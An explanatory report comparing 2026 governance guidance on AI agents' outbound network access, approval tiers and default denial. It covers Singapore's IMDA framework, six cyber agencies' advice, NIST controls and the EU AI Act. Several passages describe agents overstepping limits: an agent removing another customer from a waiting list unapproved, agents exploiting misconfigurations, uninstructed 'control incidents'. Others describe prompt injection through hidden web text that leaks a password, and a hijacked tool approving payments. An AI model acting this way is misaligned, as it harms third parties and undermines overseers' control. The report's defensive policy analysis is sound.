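Official guidance only partly helps operators decide how much to restrict an agent's network access. Singapore's government and a group of six cyber security agencies each published a guide to AI agents in the first half of 2026. Both publishers ask organisations to assess the risk of an agent's actions, but neither asks them to block all outbound traffic that isn't explicitly allowed. That rule comes from an older US catalogue of controls for computer systems in general. In October 2026, three US agencies recommended it for agents too, mainly to organisations that train and test the most capable ones.

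### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released the first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework offers guidance to organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA released the current version, 1.5, on 20 May and added a case study from the drug company MSD on 5 June without changing the version number. The framework is voluntary, and the law firm CMS calls it a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

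IMDA divides its risk factors into two groups:

- **How much harm a failure would do:** the field's tolerance for error, the agent's access to sensitive data and external systems, the range of its actions, and whether people can easily reverse them.
- **How likely a failure is:** the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, access to external systems, and reliance on an outside supplier.

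External systems are in both groups. An agent that can reach them may leak data or overload them with requests, and hostile text from outside may mislead the agent.

IMDA's reversibility factor covers only changes to data and systems, while leaks through web addresses fall under its external systems factor. A scheduled meeting is easy to move, but a change that creates a contract or a sale may be hard to reverse.

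These factors grade a planned use of an agent, much as Stanford's tiers do. For individual actions, IMDA recommends that a person approve:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments;
- unusual actions, such as opening a database outside the agent's work;
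- anything else the user wants to check, such as purchases above a chosen amount.

IMDA therefore treats a sent message as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do for messages to outsiders.

IMDA also warns that reviewers may approve requests without reading them. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change a request and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, so an organisation could learn more by planting some harmful requests and counting how many the reviewers refuse.

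### A company's three tiers

In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos replaced its internal IT helpdesk system with an agent. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with biweekly audits of a sample |
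| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security and permission changes | Nothing |

Dayos considers everything in Tier 1 fully reversible, which is doubtful. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again, but the impostor may already have read the account's email. Tier 1 also includes access requests, although granting access often means changing a permission, which Dayos puts in Tier 3. Dayos could have separated the safer requests by also asking whether a mistake could reveal information to someone not entitled to it.

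### Permitted services in Singapore's framework

For outside services, IMDA recommends that the organisation list the Model Context Protocol servers it trusts and let the agent use only those. It also recommends running code in a sandbox and limiting network access for high-risk work. Where possible, the organisation should enforce these limits with fixed controls instead of instructions in a prompt. A coding assistant with access to selected documentation, for example, may not need a web search tool.

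An organisation could follow the advice on servers and still leave outbound access open, because a list of permitted servers doesn't limit where a program in the sandbox can connect. IMDA does recommend default denial for approvals, meaning the software should refuse if the reviewer is unreachable or if the agent tries a new kind of action that no approval policy covers.

MSD applies a similar default to agents built into software from other companies. Each may act only within its supplier's product unless MSD decides otherwise. This stops an agent in one product from changing records in another, but it doesn't protect data that the supplier already holds.

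### Advice from six cyber security agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* came out on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

The agencies write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would keep an agent out of the failing build's repository until the team had removed the database password. The limit makes more sense as a starting point, because the agencies also describe safeguards for high-impact actions, which nobody would need if every organisation kept to it. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before they expand an agent's autonomy and privileges.

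An agent should have only the access its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The agencies recommend temporary credentials for high-impact actions and a new permission check at each request. They illustrate the danger of broad access with a purchasing agent that can use a company's financial systems, email and contracts. In their example, an attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made the calls.

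The agencies say a person should approve every high-impact action before it runs. They want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, and they explicitly advise against leaving that decision to the AI system. Products such as Magentic-UI and Claude Code's auto mode fit this advice poorly, because a model decides which unclear actions to show a person. The operator can write the model's rules, but the model applies them to each action.

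The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility to choose suitable safeguards. Their examples of actions where a mistake is harmful enough to need human review include network egress, system resets and the deletion of critical records, but they do not treat external reach as a separate scale.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend an approved list of tools, and defaults that make an agent stop and ask when it is uncertain. They don't recommend a general block on unlisted destinations. If an operator took their egress example to mean that a person must approve every connection, a developer running 20 tasks a day would face about 300 requests, based on the roughly 15 secure connections per task in the *Airlock* tests. It would be more practical for a person to approve a list of destinations beforehand.

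### The older rule for US federal systems

Control SC-7(5) in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, is an explicit rule to deny by default, which both guides lack. Under the current text on myctrl.tools, an organisation can apply the rule at managed interfaces (guarded crossing points such as firewalls), to systems it names, or both.

If a government department applies the rule only at the edge of its network, an agent inside may be able to reach every site the department permits for its staff. The department can limit the agent to fewer sites by applying the rule to the agent's own system.

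Open Security Architecture lists SC-7(5) in NIST's baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems. Federal agencies must start from the baseline that matches their system, but they can adjust it if they justify the change. The rule in SC-7(5) also appears in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, a copy of NIST's requirements for contractors and other outside organisations that hold sensitive government information.

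Under a neighbouring control on external telecommunications services, the organisation records why it needs each exception and for how long, reviews the exceptions regularly, and removes those it no longer needs. An operator could keep the same record for each site on an agent's allowlist.

NIST has a separate control, Prevent Exfiltration (SC-7(10)), but NIST Mapper shows it in none of the baselines. The baselines require agencies with moderate- and high-impact systems to restrict destinations, but not to adopt this further control against leaks through permitted sites.

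### New US guidance for agents

NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) on 16 October, three months after the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. They call these systems "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".

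This guidance does call for denying outbound access by default. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include strict network allowlists, with traffic passing through a monitored gateway. Operators should expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They should also assess the risks before each run, and leaders must be satisfied before the run starts or resumes.

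The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits. The definition excludes actions that an attacker instructed. If hidden text on a web page makes the team's agent leak the database password, that is a security incident but not a control incident. If the agent publishes the password uninstructed and against the team's rules, that could be a control incident.

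*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), by a security company's co-founder, criticises the practices for leaving victims exposed. One of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, so the agencies haven't ignored victims. But the practices are mainly for organisations whose agents cause an incident, and a victim such as Hugging Face may have to respond before it knows whose agent is responsible.

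NIST's controls for agents are unfinished. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt NIST's catalogue of controls to different kinds of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. The project's page, as updated on 20 October, offered a draft outline only for predictive AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) gives 2027 as the target for completing the series.

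NIST has also published or planned related work:

- On 27 October, it released ten principles for managing agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, with people brought in as the stakes rise.
- On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and possible defences, with comments open until 18 December.
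- NIST also plans guidance on responding to incidents that involve autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but it grades AI systems by their purpose rather than by each action. Its human-oversight duties, in Article 14, cover only systems it classes as high-risk, which generally include software that screens job applicants but not an agent that fixes software builds.

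Once these duties apply, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can monitor it, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The Act doesn't set tiers for tool calls, but reversibility affects how a provider can meet the duty. A recruitment agent can't take back a rejection email that an applicant has read, so it would probably need a person's approval before sending one.

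Data-protection law also applies when an agent handles personal data. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that regulators in France, Spain and the UK have published commentary on agents.

### How the texts compare

| Text | Basis for judging risk | Default denial of egress? | Binding? | Who approves exceptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Severity, reversibility and external reach, among other factors | No, but it advises limited network access for high-risk work | No | A person, at points the organisation sets; users may add their own |
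| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Severity, likelihood and reversibility | No, but it suggests human review of egress when a mistake would be costly | No | A person, at points the designer or operator sets |
| NIST control SC-7(5) | Impact level of the whole system | Yes | Yes, for US federal systems with moderate or high impact | The organisation that runs the system |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Severity scores and a risk assessment before each run | Yes, through strict allowlists | No | Leaders decide whether a run may start or resume |
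| EU AI Act | The system's purpose | No | Yes, for high-risk systems | It has no rule on network exceptions |

### Who should set tiers and grant exceptions?

An agent's developer can learn from failures across all its customers and can make the safest setting the default, which protects customers who never look at the settings. But it doesn't know which of a customer's files are confidential, and it may lose business if its product interrupts people too often. Some developers leave the decision to the customer, as Vercel does by giving its sandboxes open internet access.

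The organisation that deploys the agent knows what its data is worth and which services its work requires. IMDA holds deployers accountable for their agents' actions and makes their leaders responsible for defining permitted uses and limits on data access. A deployer can also enforce limits that employees can't switch off. In one of IMDA's case studies, a human resources director authorises the terms of each month's payroll run, including a maximum total payment, and secure hardware blocks anything beyond them. But these controls can delay work. If a security office takes two days to approve a documentation site, developers may switch to a tool the office doesn't control.

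The user knows the purpose of the task and is often present when the agent is blocked. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's examples, lets users or organisations choose permissions for each project, so a prototype with no live passwords can have looser rules. But users want the task finished, tire of approval requests and can be deceived, as in Anthropic's test with the fake work prompt. IMDA's rule that users can't give an agent more authority than they have limits the damage, but it helps little if the user has access to everything.

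Users are also poorly placed to accept risks on behalf of other people. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. Even if the user had approved it, the other customer would have lost their place for the user's benefit. An employer that profits from an action has the same conflict of interest.

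A sensible division of responsibility is for the developer to block unlisted destinations by default and the deploying organisation to set the maximum access. Users could then tighten the limits or request temporary exceptions, but not approve their own requests to send data outside.

If the engineer fixing the build needs a manual on an unlisted site, a colleague who isn't waiting for the repair could check that the session contains no password, then allow the agent to read that site until the end of the day. If the agent needs to upload test data to a new outside service, the person responsible for that data should decide. Both exceptions would have a recorded reason and an expiry date, as in NIST's control on telecommunications services.

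Someone who runs an agent at home is both deployer and user, with no colleague to review an exception. The developer's default settings therefore matter most to people working alone. The Australian Signals Directorate advises them to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.
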